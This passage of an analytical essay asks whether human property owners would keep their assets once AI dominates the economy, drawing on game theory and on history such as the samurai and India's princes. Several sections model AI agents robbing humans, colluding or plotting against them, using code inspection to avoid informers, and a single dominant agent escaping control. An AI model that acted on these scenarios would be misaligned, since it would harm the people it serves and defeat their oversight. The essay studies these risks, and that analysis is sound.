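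This sum leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic in saying that discounting would generally just mean that more deals were needed. Even an endless series of deals worth 3 each is worth more than 5,000 today only if the discount factor from one deal to the next is above 0.9994. Hardly anyone is that patient if deals happen once a year, but if they happen daily, a yearly discount factor of about 0.80 would be enough. The peace therefore depends on humans having something to sell very often, or something much more valuable to sell.

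Even then, trade doesn't rule out war, because both sides will still attack if each expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant the rights early to show that humans intend to trade. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence, such as research finding less conflict today between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where both communities had something to sell and a history of trading with each other.

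Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if humans have nothing to offer. Humans could sell land and other resources, but only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. Renting would bring in money for longer, but it would not make a human landowner any safer, because an AI tenant that took the land would lose nothing and could stop paying rent.

They therefore put their hopes in comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse than you at a job if your own time is worth more elsewhere. Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI could hire people to maintain its servers, even if its robots would do the work better, to free its scarce chips for more valuable work. This works if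 the AI is short of chips, since people don't need AI chips to live. If it is short of energy, it has a reason to take the energy that keeps people alive.

Comparative advantage shows that trading can be better than having no dealings at all, but not that it is better than stealing. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an attack ends the trade because it kills or disables the other side. But an AI could take the woman's fund without injuring her, then offer her a job maintaining servers, which she would now badly need. Her labour would protect her property only if she and enough others refused to work for whoever had robbed them.

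### What a superintelligence would leave people

Thompson considers four cases. The most hopeful is his zinc model, in which a human government could punish an AI for stealing. That case relies on human force and could in principle protect owners whether or not they work. In the other three cases, the AI is too strong to punish.

In one of them, several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move their zinc production from one territory to another. An AI that takes everything drives people away, so it may do better to take less and keep them. This helps people who can take their productive capacity with them, such as skilled workers, but it doesn't help the woman.

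In another, a single AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. It becomes Olson's stationary bandit. Suppose it can seize 100 this year and then only 10 a year, because people have lost the means or the will to produce, or it can tax them 40 every year. Thompson's condition for choosing the tax is

δ(100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40,

so the AI needs a discount factor of at least 0.67. If output would stay at 100 after the seizure, the left-hand side is zero and no amount of patience is enough.

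Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers have suggested to stop them seeking power, could make them rob people more thoroughly. A human ruler who commands AI will die one day and may fear a coup before then, and so may be less patient. A zinc miner might therefore be better off under the AI, which can wait for the miner's future output. For the woman, it makes no difference which of them rules, because she has no future output for either to wait for.

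The last case is an AI that gets only one chance to take anything. Thompson borrows the solution from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, so there is little to steal, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. If trade would be worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people would be worth 6, the AI will pay in advance when its discount factor is at least 0.6. This works because nobody can steal zinc that people have not yet mined. It would not protect the woman's fund, because the fund already exists and she can't stop the factories from making next year's goods.

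Thompson acknowledges that a patient AI might enslave people but argues that it would still feed them, educate them and give them medical care if that made them more productive. Slaves own nothing, so an AI that benefits from people's output could keep them alive and healthy without leaving them any property. He also thinks that an AI that did not rely on human inputs would have little reason to steal. That seems doubtful, because such an AI might still want people's land and electricity.

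Except for the threat of punishment, each of these restraints depends on something people have yet to do, such as sowing a field, financing a mine or repairing a server. Rentiers who do some useful work are partly protected, though more as workers than as owners. Pure rentiers have no such protection if, as the writer Fernando Borretti claims, AI systems would keep working after their owners had been dispossessed. Guive's argument avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on human labour. He thinks AIs would leave rentiers' property alone to keep their own secure.

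## The argument that owners without leverage lose their assets

Many people who write about AI expect the opposite of what Guive expects. They think owners keep their assets only while they can make trouble for anyone who might take them, and that automation will leave most people unable to make any. The argument has four steps:

1. Property claims last only while powerful people or institutions uphold them.
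2. The powerful uphold them because owners can withhold things the powerful need: work, taxes, military service and votes that count.
3. Automation ends the need for all of these.
4. Sooner or later, therefore, the powerful stop protecting people who own things but have nothing to withhold.

The argument came up in responses to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh about an economy in which machines can replace workers and income increasingly goes to the machines' owners. *Dos Capital* collects some of these responses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, compared relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, thought that people who trust their shares to stay valuable are consoling themselves, much like people who trust their labour to stay valuable.

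It is hard to dispute that property depends on the powerful, though the powerful are usually many people, and each may enforce the rules because the others do. Most of the disagreement is about why they enforce the rules. If owners' leverage is one reason among several, losing it weakens their protection without ending it. The conclusion that owners without leverage lose their assets follows only if nothing else would restrain the powerful.

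### Promises to people who are losing power

Promises that people obtain while they have leverage often fail later, so getting one now might not protect their property. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics partly for explaining why. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) gives a simple version of their model.

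A small elite rules over the masses. Everyone has an asset that earns A in the formal sector or a smaller amount, B, in the informal sector, where ordinary people can hide a fraction 1 − θ of their income. The elite sets taxes after people have committed their assets, so it takes everything it can see. The masses expect this and stay in the informal sector, living on what they can hide. They can also revolt. In the model a revolution always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy and leaves only a fraction μ. The masses revolt if

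μA > (1 − θ)B.

Suppose A is 100, B is 60 and people can hide half their informal income. They live on 30 each, so they will revolt if a revolution would leave more than 30 per cent of the economy intact. The elite could promise lower taxes, but nobody would believe the promise, because the elite would gain by raising taxes again once the threat of revolt had passed. So it gives people the vote, which lets them set taxes themselves. If both sides could make binding promises, the elite would never extend the vote. It would agree to low taxes in return for a payment, and everyone would be better off than without the deal.

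An elite that considers giving up power in return for compensation faces a commitment problem. The reformers may sincerely intend to pay, but they have no reason to once the elite has given up its power. The Tasmanians faced the same problem on Flinders Island, and humans would face it too if they handed the economy over to AI agents or to a government commanding them.

The woman with the index fund fits the model awkwardly. She can't hide any of her fund, so if the government took it all she would have nothing to lose by revolting, and under the formula she should revolt. But a government with an army of drones is protected because her revolution would fail, a possibility the model leaves out. If p is the chance of success and failed rebels get nothing, the condition becomes pμA > (1 − θ)B. As p falls to zero, the threat disappears however badly the government treats her. Acemoglu (2026),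 in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, calls the capacity for unrest and revolution "de facto power", and it is what gives people without formal rights a say in politics.

When the British left in 1947, most of India's princes signed their territories over to the new state, and in return the Indian constitution guaranteed them annual payments, known as privy purses. By 1970, when Indira Gandhi's government tried to end the payments, the princes had nothing left to sign over. The government's bill fell one vote short in the upper house, and the Supreme Court struck down a presidential order that would have had much the same effect. Gandhi then won a large majority in the 1971 election, and that December Parliament amended the constitution to end the payments, about two decades after they were guaranteed. The princes kept their palaces and much of their other private property. The income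 they lost depended on the state paying it every year, so it was more like the woman's dividends than her flat.

Rulers sometimes have a reason to accept limits on their own power. Myerson (2019) points out that a leader fighting for power needs supporters, who know that he may ignore them after he has won. A leader constrained by a constitution can recruit more easily, because supporters have more reason to trust his promises. Governments and AI companies still need workers, voters and investors, so people could demand such constraints now. But a constraint that works because officials and soldiers would refuse to break it is of little use once machines have replaced them.

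### What oil wealth does to governments

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* previews an automated economy by looking at the few countries whose governments can already manage without most of their citizens' work. It argues that powerful institutions look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten the institution's power by voting or revolting. AI removes the economic reason, just as oil does in a rentier state. Ross's *Politics of the resource curse* traces the modern use of "rentier state" to 1970, when Hossein Mahdavy applied it to states that receive substantial income from foreigners for a resource. The resource curse is the tendency of such countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

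Outcomes vary widely among resource-rich autocracies, however. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

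Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a Marxist rebellion in the south. This supports the leverage argument, since people who were of little use to the treasury did well where they posed a threat. *The Intelligence Curse* doubts that such threats would work against a state with AI surveillance and drones, and warns that a ruler who has bought people off can always go back to repression. But Oman's rebellion was over by the late 1970s, and child mortality kept falling for another thirty years, possibly because the sultan feared another rebellion or because the clinics and schools had become hard to take away.

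Norway is the exception usually cited. It had a stable democracy and an honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and its sovereign wealth fund was worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian when Drago and Laine wrote. Research they cite finds that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Nusrat Molla of Princeton's Andlinger Center for Energy and the Environment agrees that strong institutions prevent the resource curse but notes that resource wealth tends to weaken them, because people have less reason to hold a government to account when it doesn't need to tax them. Norway has resisted this for half a century, but it has not been a full test because oil supplies only about 30 per cent of state revenue and Norwegians still do the country's work.

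The analogy is also weaker for property than for public services. A government that stops building schools neglects people without taking anybody's flat. In *The Intelligence Curse*, landlords and energy companies make more money than ever, because land and energy are still useful. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, even predicts that AI will further entrench existing powers. On this view, people who own nothing are in the most danger. The woman, who has a fund, would be safer than them unless somebody also had a reason to take owners' assets.

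### How the state could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in more detail how people might lose their leverage in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to function. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of it. Companies make coffee because people want it, and people can pay for it mainly because they have jobs.

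The state depends on people in three ways that bear on property:

- Taxes: a government that lives on its citizens' earnings has a reason to keep them productive. One that taxes AI companies needs those companies instead.
- Force: a government that mistreats the families its soldiers and police come from risks a coup. Drones have no families.
- Law: judges and officials use their own judgement when they apply rules. AI systems could take over that work and write laws too complicated for people to follow.

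All of this can happen without anyone planning it. A government automates its army because its rivals are doing so, and a company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have less and less say over what the economy does, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food and energy. The first is compatible with perfectly secure property, and only some routes to the second involve expropriation. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge similarly doubts that owning the capital would keep people in charge of a competitive AI economy, even if they owned everything at the start. So someone could accept most of the gradual disempowerment thesis and still expect the woman to keep receiving her dividends.

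How soon people will lose their leverage is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technology will keep advancing without interruption. In July 2026 Acemoglu told *AI & Tech Brief* (Guggenheim 2026) that AI was likely to displace about 10 per cent of jobs within a decade. If he is right, most workers will still be able to strike in 2036. Acemoglu has long been sceptical about AI's effect on productivity, and others expect much faster change. A slow transition wouldn't refute the leverage argument, but it would give people more time to use the leverage they have.

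### Borretti's three stages

Fernando Borretti's June 2026 essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* applies the argument to owners most directly. He assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work as well as people can, and more cheaply. In his scenario, companies first replace their workers, and then the state dispossesses the rich. Finally, machines replace the human officials, because a government that has to wait for people to wake up and read a briefing loses to one run by machines.

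At the second stage, a billionaire is in the same position as the woman, but with a larger fund. Machines run the companies and the state holds the weapons, so neither the companies nor the state needs shareholders. Then a war breaks out and the government wants the factories. The owners sue, and the government arrests them and transfers their shares. Generals and members of Congress now sit on the board of Raytheon, an arms maker, and its AI chief executive continues building missiles.

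Borretti expects readers to object that countries which respect property do better than countries which don't. He answers that those countries do better because people work less when they expect to be robbed, but that an obedient AI will keep working no matter who owns the company. He compares such AIs to bees, which carry on working after the beekeeper has taken the honey.

If AI is that obedient, Borretti is right that seizure would not reduce the state's output, and a ruler would lose the main reason for restraint that Olson identified. But the state would not necessarily gain much from seizure. A government that needs missiles can order them and pay for them out of taxes. In the Second World War, the US government told factories what to make and taxed excess profits at up to 95 per cent, but it left most shareholders in place. It needed their managers, whereas a government with AI would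 not. Still, owners who obey orders and pay heavy taxes are not much of an obstacle, and Borretti gives little reason to remove them except that they might complain.

He also thinks the rich have less political power than people suppose, but Acemoglu and Robinson's *Persistence of Power Elites and Institutions* describes a way they can have more. In its model, landowners who lose formal power to a new democracy spend more on other kinds of power, such as lobbying or paramilitary forces, and can keep much of what they had. So wealth can buy leverage for people who do no useful work. Large shareholders in AI companies could try this while their money still buys things. The woman's fund is too small to buy her much influence, although millions of small owners acting together might be able to buy it.

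Borretti's bees own nothing, but AI agents might have property of their own and work to increase it. They would then have something to lose, and expropriating them could reduce output for the same reason that it does with people. His argument that seizure does no economic harm doesn't cover such agents. He also assumes that AI would obey when the state takes over Raytheon, yet later in the essay he doubts that a superhuman AI would be content to serve people for ever. If it weren't, the government could not count on it to go back to building missiles.

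However, ownership by AIs would not automatically protect humans. Suppose AI-owned firms earn 90 a year, human-owned firms earn 10, and the state taxes both at 30 per cent, collecting 27 from the AI-owned firms and 3 from the human-owned ones. If it seizes the human-owned firms, it gets all 10 of their earnings instead of 3, a gain of 7. The state would lose revenue overall only if the seizure frightened AI owners into cutting their output by more than about 26 per cent, which would reduce their tax payments by more than 7. If they believed that only humans were at risk of seizure, they might not cut output at all.

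### Groups that outlived their usefulness

Japan's samurai are a good historical test of this argument, because a new way of fighting made them redundant. They were hereditary warriors who lived on stipends, which took up about a third of government spending when conscription was introduced in 1873. The government taxed the stipends, offered to buy them out, and in 1876 forced the samurai who still had them to exchange them for bonds. For most, the interest came to less than a labourer's wage, and inflation soon reduced the value of the bonds. A conscript army defeated the largest samurai revolt, in Satsuma in 1877. Most of the officials who ended the stipends were samurai themselves, so fellow feeling gave little protection. But the samurai still got partial compensation, and the former lords lived comfortably on their far larger bonds.

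Germany's princes did better at first. They lost their thrones in the revolution of 1918, but the courts often upheld their claims to land and castles. In June 1926 the country voted on whether to expropriate them without compensation. About 14.5 million people voted in favour and very few against, but the proposal failed because it needed half of all registered voters, or about 20 million. Later that year Prussia's former royal family reached a settlement that left it with large estates and 15 million marks. The princes still had powerful friends, including President Hindenburg, but they had no armies and were hardly essential to the economy.

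After the Second World War, the Soviet authorities confiscated every estate of more than 100 hectares in their zone of Germany without compensation. Noble families in the western zones mostly kept their estates. Landowners were no more useful or dangerous in the west than in the east, so leverage doesn't explain the difference. It mattered more whether the occupying power saw a reason to keep the old rules of ownership.

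Farmers in the European Union have kept their influence despite losing nearly all their economic importance. Farming accounts for little more than 1 per cent of the EU's economy, but about a third of the EU's 2021–27 budget goes to farm policy. Farmers still have leverage because they vote and can block motorways with tractors, so their case is better evidence that leverage can outlast economic importance than that people don't need leverage. Europe's landed aristocracies are a less useful comparison, because most of them declined without anybody seizing their land.

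Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, offer a present-day counterexample. Almost every rich country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, such as the elderly and the disabled. Trammell and Ho explain that this can sustain itself because any rich person who evades tax would be forced to pay by a legal system funded by the others' taxes, so each of them complies. The recipients don't need to be useful for this to work. But they do vote, and nearly everyone expects to be old one day, so it is unclear how much of the arrangement would survive if neither of these mattered.

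These cases fit a weaker version of the argument better than the four-step version. Losing their function made the samurai and the Indian princes more vulnerable, especially where the state paid their income every year. But it didn't make seizure inevitable, and how much they lost depended heavily on who ruled them and what those rulers thought property was for.

### How long is "eventually"?

A prediction that owners will eventually lose their assets could mean within ten years or within ten thousand. Suppose an owner has a 0.5 per cent chance of losing a property claim each year. The chance that the claim survives t years is 0.995ᵗ, which is 82 per cent after 40 years, 61 per cent after 100 and under 1 per cent after 1,000. These odds are tolerable for an owner with 40 years to live, but terrible for one who hopes her descendants will always be able to live off their property.

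The risk may not stay constant. If it starts at 0.5 per cent a year and halves every century, the yearly risks add up to 0.5 in the first century, 0.25 in the second and 0.125 in the third, approaching a total of 1. About e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, of claims then survive for good. If the risk falls too slowly, however, the surviving fraction still shrinks towards zero. For example, a risk of 0.5/(100 + t) in year t starts at the same level, but leaves only about 30 per cent of claims after 1,000 years and 10 per cent after 10,000.

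The leverage argument therefore holds only if the yearly risks add up without limit. It isn't enough for the risk to stay above zero. The total might grow without limit if each new generation of rulers or AI agents reconsiders whether to go on paying people it doesn't need. It might level off if habits of enforcement grow stronger over time, or if people can build AI systems that keep old promises and that nobody can reprogram. Nobody has measured any of this, and the 0.5 per cent is only an illustration.

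Seizures also tend to hit many owners at once, as in Russia in 1917 and eastern Germany in 1945. If a single decree would take everyone's property, there is a 61 per cent chance that everyone still has theirs after a century and a 39 per cent chance that no one does. If AI speeds up political change tenfold, owners could face a century's worth of risk in ten years.

### Giving everyone capital

Some economists want to make everyone an owner before wages disappear. Trammell and Ho order the main proposals by how much control people would have over the machines that produce their income. People who rely on the generosity of the rich would have none. Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash. A sovereign wealth fund owns shares on the public's behalf and pays out the dividends. Under universal basic capital, each person holds the shares directly, votes them, and receives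 the dividends even if the company moves abroad.

Kulveit and colleagues explain why cash from the government might make people less secure. If the state becomes the main distributor of wealth that AI has produced, people depend on a state that no longer needs them, which gives it leverage over them. The problem of making the economy serve people's interests then becomes the problem of making the government serve them.

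Universal basic capital is meant to reduce this dependence, but a parliament that can cut a basic income can also pass a law cancelling people's shares. Cancelling shares might be politically harder. India's princes, for example, lost their payments but kept their palaces. Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital partly because its value rises automatically with the stock of capital, but they want to ban people from selling their holdings, since inequality would otherwise return. The ban would stop the woman from exchanging her shares for something harder to take, such as a house with a garden. Growiec and colleagues also accept that if AI stopped respecting human property rights, it could set people's incomes at zero and redistribution policies would be irrelevant. Their analysis of these policies assumes that AI continues to respect those rights.

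The last proposal on Trammell and Ho's list is meant to give owners leverage. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment with a switch that could shut it down or destroy it. Trammell and Ho admit that this sounds cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly, but they include it because switching off a machine would work like a strike.

The woman's threat to switch off her machine from home would be more believable than a threat to sabotage a data centre, because once somebody had seized the machine, she would lose nothing more by switching it off, unless the taker could punish her for it. But it would be hard to keep the switch working. AI agents would build and service the equipment, so they, or a government that commanded them, could disconnect the switch before taking anything.

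## Law as a shared commitment to punish takers

Under Robin Hanson's 2009 argument, the woman would be protected without a switch or any other weapon. He had asked a class of students what future robots they would like, and most wanted weak ones with low status. Most experts at a workshop around the same time thought it vital that robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing.

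Hanson compared living with robots to moving abroad. People who move for work want a country where others value their skills. People who move to retire care less about that, because they expect to sell few skills, but they still want low prices and protection from theft. Once robots are vastly more capable than humans, everyone is in the retiree's position, and it matters most that the robots obey the law. If robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves, he expects human savings to buy a comfortable place in a very rich world, though not a central one.

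Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2*, a later post answering the philosopher David Chalmers, suggests that courts begin by strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, through which older generations save for old age and pay younger ones to keep old loyalties. Hanson expects later generations to hesitate to break contracts of a kind that everyone relies on. He thinks this approach is far easier than Chalmers's ideal of proving that AI systems and all their successors will have benign values.

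Neither post says much about who would stop a robot that broke the law, or why. Retirees abroad also have more leverage than the comparison suggests. They can go home, their embassy can complain, and a country that robbed them would attract no more retirees. The woman has nowhere else to go, so Hanson needs to explain why robots would defend her when they could limit the law's protection to robots.

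### A ruler and two groups of citizens

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. A ruler can try to rob either or both of two groups, A and B. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist. The ruler fails only if both resist, and a group that resists loses something whether or not the ruler fails.

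The economists Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, put numbers on this game and tested it on volunteers. A robbery costs the victim 6 but brings the ruler only 3, because the struggle destroys half of what he takes. He can rob A and pass 1 of his 3 to B. Resisting costs 1. Compared with a round in which the ruler robs nobody, A and B then gain or lose these amounts:

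| When the ruler robs A and pays B | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither resists | −6 | +1 |
| Only A resists | −7 | +1 |
| Only B resists | −6 | 0 |
| Both resist, and the robbery fails | −1 | −1 |

If they play only once, B does better by standing aside, whatever A does. A can see this and gives in, since resisting alone would raise its loss from 6 to 7. The ruler then robs A, and may even get away with robbing both groups if each expects the other to give in.

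Repetition can change this. Suppose each group resists any robbery of the other, but if either ever stands aside, the ruler robs both from then on and neither resists. By standing aside B gains 2 today, the difference between +1 and −1, and loses 6 in every later round. B therefore helps A if

6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,

which is true whenever the discount factor δ is at least 0.25. Almost anyone is that patient. The ruler expects both groups to resist, so he robs nobody.

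Patience makes this outcome possible but does not guarantee it. The ruler could also rob A in every round, with A and B giving in because each expects the other to. In Cason and Mui's experiment with 378 people, leaders who played repeatedly with the same two subjects still chose to rob at least half the time, nearly always by paying one subject to let them rob the other. They also punished subjects who helped a victim. Among the eight-round games where robbery became the norm, there were nine in which only the paid subject had resisted the first robbery. In eight of those nine, the leader robbed that subject next. When the experimenters hid from the leader which subject had resisted, bystanders helped significantly more often.

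Private messages between the subjects also helped a lot. In a version played only once, Cason and Mui found that leaders robbed nobody in 7 per cent of cases without messages and in 25 to 37 per cent with them. When they had teams instead of individuals play the repeated game, leaders robbed and victims resisted at the same rates. So defenders seem to need a way to talk that the taker cannot overhear, which humans would struggle to find in a state whose AI reads every message.

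### Agreeing on what counts as theft

People can't resist a theft together unless they agree that one has happened. In Hadfield and Weingast's *What is Law?* (2011), two buyers pay a seller in advance, and there are no police to make the seller deliver. Suppose each pays 100, a proper delivery costs the seller 55, and the seller's discount factor is 0.9. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 55. If only that buyer refuses to deal for the next period, the seller loses a profit of 45, worth 40.5 today, so cheating is still profitable. If both buyers refuse, the seller loses 81, which is more than the 55 saved by cheating.

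The unharmed buyer must therefore join a boycott over somebody else's loss. The two buyers may also disagree about which deliveries are bad enough to deserve one. Hadfield and Weingast's solution is for a third party, such as a merchants' guild or village elders, to set a public standard. The unharmed buyer then joins boycotts to keep her own protection, because staying out would signal that the standard no longer suits her, and neither buyer could count on the other again. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), Hadfield and Weingast argue that the rule of law is an equilibrium of this kind, which is why poor countries have had so little success copying the courts and constitutions of rich ones.

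A common standard can also restrain a government from inside. Dragu and Polborn argue that well-known human rights laws help administrators predict whether their colleagues would refuse an unlawful order. An official who expects to refuse alone will probably obey. If a human-led state used copies of one AI model as its officials, they would not have this problem of predicting each other, because the copies would tend to refuse or obey together. The woman's fund would then depend on whether the state had trained them to follow the law or the ruler.

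The standard doesn't have to cover everyone. Hadfield and Weingast imagine a third buyer, a peasant, whose help in the boycott the other two don't need. In their model, those two can keep a law that doesn't treat cheating the peasant as a wrong. The law has to cover him only if the boycott might someday need him to succeed. The woman is in the peasant's position, since no AI firm would notice if she stopped buying from it.

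History has examples of such laws. Mittal and Weingast (2013) argue in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that, slavery apart, American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 and became so again for white men after the Civil War. England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 is a main example in Weingast's *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005). The Tories had stood by while Stuart kings attacked the Whigs, until James II turned on the Tories too. The two parties then agreed on limits to royal power that both would defend. Catholic landowners in Ireland got nothing from it. Their share of Irish land fell from about 22 per cent in 1688 to 14 per cent in 1703. Many had fought for James and lost, so the confiscations were partly a penalty for the war, but an act of 1704 barred all Catholics from buying land, even those who had never fought.

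### A majority that sides with the victim

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, at first doubted Hanson's claim. She thought a strong AI would take a person's property whenever the property was worth more than the resources needed to take it plus whatever the person might have produced with it. She later decided that she had been reasoning about one AI dealing with one person, and that her conclusion might not hold for large numbers of each.

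Without law, the strongest coalition of agents takes what it wants, and fighting keeps resuming because coalitions change. Grace describes law as a solution in which the members of a very large group commit in advance to side with whoever is attacked, so that any robber faces a stronger opponent. This depends on the group's share of power rather than its share of the population, so billions of helpless humans would not threaten the arrangement as long as enough powerful agents kept their commitment.

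The majority could still agree to rob the helpless. Grace's main answer is that such a plot is dangerous to organise, because the plotter has to win over most of the agents that punish robbery before any of them reports it. Even listening without reporting can be an offence. Suppose each recruit has a 1 per cent chance of informing. A plot that needs 50 recruits then has about a 61 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of staying secret, and one that needs 500 has less than a 1 per cent chance. Grace adds that members of a successful plot might fear being its next victims.

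This arithmetic overstates how well the law protects property, because a majority that robs by statute doesn't need secrecy. Indira Gandhi's government publicly proposed ending the princes' payments, and nobody risked prison by voting for it. Grace would call a statute that let people rob a minority a breach of law in her sense, but that doesn't make it more dangerous to propose. The woman should worry more about a bill that taxes human dividends at 100 per cent than about a secret plot.

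Grace also concedes that humans may leave the weak alone out of compassion or conformity, which AI agents might lack, so she thinks the safety of the elderly is weak evidence about the effect of law. She suggests looking at groups that most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. Her impression is that they fare badly but much better than they would without law, though she hasn't looked into it extensively.

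### Defending someone who can't return the favour

A commitment to help victims makes sense for agents that might need help themselves one day. The woman has little to offer in return. She can promise not to steal from AI agents, but she couldn't steal from them anyway.

Weingast's game can be extended to include a human owner whose resistance makes no difference. A and B are AI agents that can stop a taker if both resist. The taker robs the owner of 6, keeps 1 and pays A and B 1 each. The taker, A and B are all better off than if they had left her alone, and they can repeat this until she has nothing left.

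A and B might still defend her if each treated a failure to help her the same as a failure to help the other. As before, an agent that stood aside would gain 2 in the current round and lose 6 in every later round, so any agent with a discount factor of at least 0.25 would resist.

The general principle is to punish those who fail to punish. Suppose an AI agent would lose 1 by helping the woman, and would lose 10 if other agents stopped trading with it because it didn't help. It will help if it thinks refusing carries more than a 10 per cent chance of a boycott. The other agents join the boycott because they would face one themselves if they kept trading with it, so none of them has to care about the woman or gain from her survival.

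The same method can enforce almost any rule, as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proved in their 1992 article "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups". AI agents could boycott any agent that refused to join in robbing humans. And if every agent expects no boycott, helping the woman costs 1 and brings nothing, so no agent helps and their expectation proves correct. Hadfield and Weingast leave such strategies out of their model, partly because it is hard to give anyone a reason for following them except that everybody else does.

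So it matters a great deal which rule the agents start with. The taker, A and B would each gain 1 a round if they all switched to a rule that left the woman out, but an agent that switched before the others would count as a shirker and lose 6 a round. Existing law is a focal point, an outcome people settle on because each expects the others to. If AI agents start out in a legal system that already protects human owners, that protection may last because no agent can safely be the first to drop it. Existing law gives human owners no such help if the agents build their own system from scratch, and little if the agents can find a safe way to switch together.

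### One dominant agent, a few, or millions

Grace accepts that an agent more powerful than everyone else combined need not worry about the law, because it is a majority by itself, as is a ruler who commands all the machines. In practice, the danger grows gradually with the agent's share of the world's force. An agent with 51 per cent would suffer terrible losses in beating the other 49 per cent, so the others could still protect the woman if they were really prepared to fight over her fund. Their willingness to fight would hardly matter against an agent with 99 per cent.

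Plots are much easier when a few agents dominate. If three of them hold more power than everyone else together, the plotter needs only two recruits, and if each has a 1 per cent chance of informing, the plot has about a 98 per cent chance of staying secret. The three could divide human property equally among themselves, and nobody outside the deal would be strong enough to stop them. But a single refusal also matters a great deal. If one of three equal agents defends the woman, the other two must either give up or fight a damaging war for half her fund each. Her safety depends heavily on the character of particular agents.

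The protection that millions of agents give against a plot to take property depends on how many of them decide independently. Copies of one model are likely to give much the same answer to the same question, so a plotter who needs 500 copies may face a single 1 per cent risk of being reported rather than 500 separate ones. The plot is hopeless if the model would report it, but otherwise having more copies gives no protection. The number of independent decision-makers could be very small even in an economy with billions of agents. If a company or government can retrain all the copies overnight, it may be the only one.

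### Agents that can read one another's code

AI agents might also be able to cooperate in ways that people can't. In the AXRP interview, Filan pointed out that developers can log an AI's training data and examine its artificial neurons, so AIs might be able to check how alike they are. Guive said that before starting a business with somebody, he would like to run a simulated copy of that person through a thousand situations to see if it defrauded him.

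The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that players can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, without courts or future dealings, if they submit programs that can read each other's code before moving. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise attacks. In Salib and Goldstein's version of the game, two agents that submitted this program would get 3,000 each. If either switched to a different program, it would get 1,000 at most, so neither has a reason to change.

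This could help or hurt human owners. A plotter that can inspect its recruits before telling them anything need not fear informers, which removes Grace's main obstacle. The agents could also switch to a new rule at the same moment, so that none had to go first. But an AI could use the same openness to prove that it would defend human property and shun any agent that didn't. Better coordination helps the agents do whatever they jointly want, but it doesn't make them want to protect human owners.

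This kind of trust has limits. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states fight mainly because they hide information from one another or can't bind themselves to keep an agreement. His *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006) describes how private information also makes it hard for citizens to rebel together, since each sees only how the government has treated them personally. Showing one's code helps with both problems but solves neither. An agent might show one program and run another, or replace the program later. Its code would not reveal how many weapons it had built. Nobody can yet read a large neural network as they might read Tennenholtz's few lines, so it is risky to rely on what the network appears committed to doing.

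Agents that didn't fully trust one another might instead build an enforcer together, such as a robot police force whose design all of them had inspected. They would then face a problem that *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk 2019) describes among human elites, who rely on the state to discipline defectors in their own ranks but must also stop it from abusing its power. If the agents solved this problem, the list of owners the enforcer protected could become very hard to change. A human owner on that list would be safer than she could be by relying on the agents' goodwill, but one left off it would have little hope of being added later.

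Guive doesn't think superior coordination would by itself cause humans to lose their property. A man who sells ice cream on the beach couldn't understand Amazon's software or corporate structure even after years of lessons, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. In Guive's view, people take part in whatever level of commerce they can understand, as long as both sides grew up in the same system of property rights. Ants are different because they can't grasp the idea of a trade.

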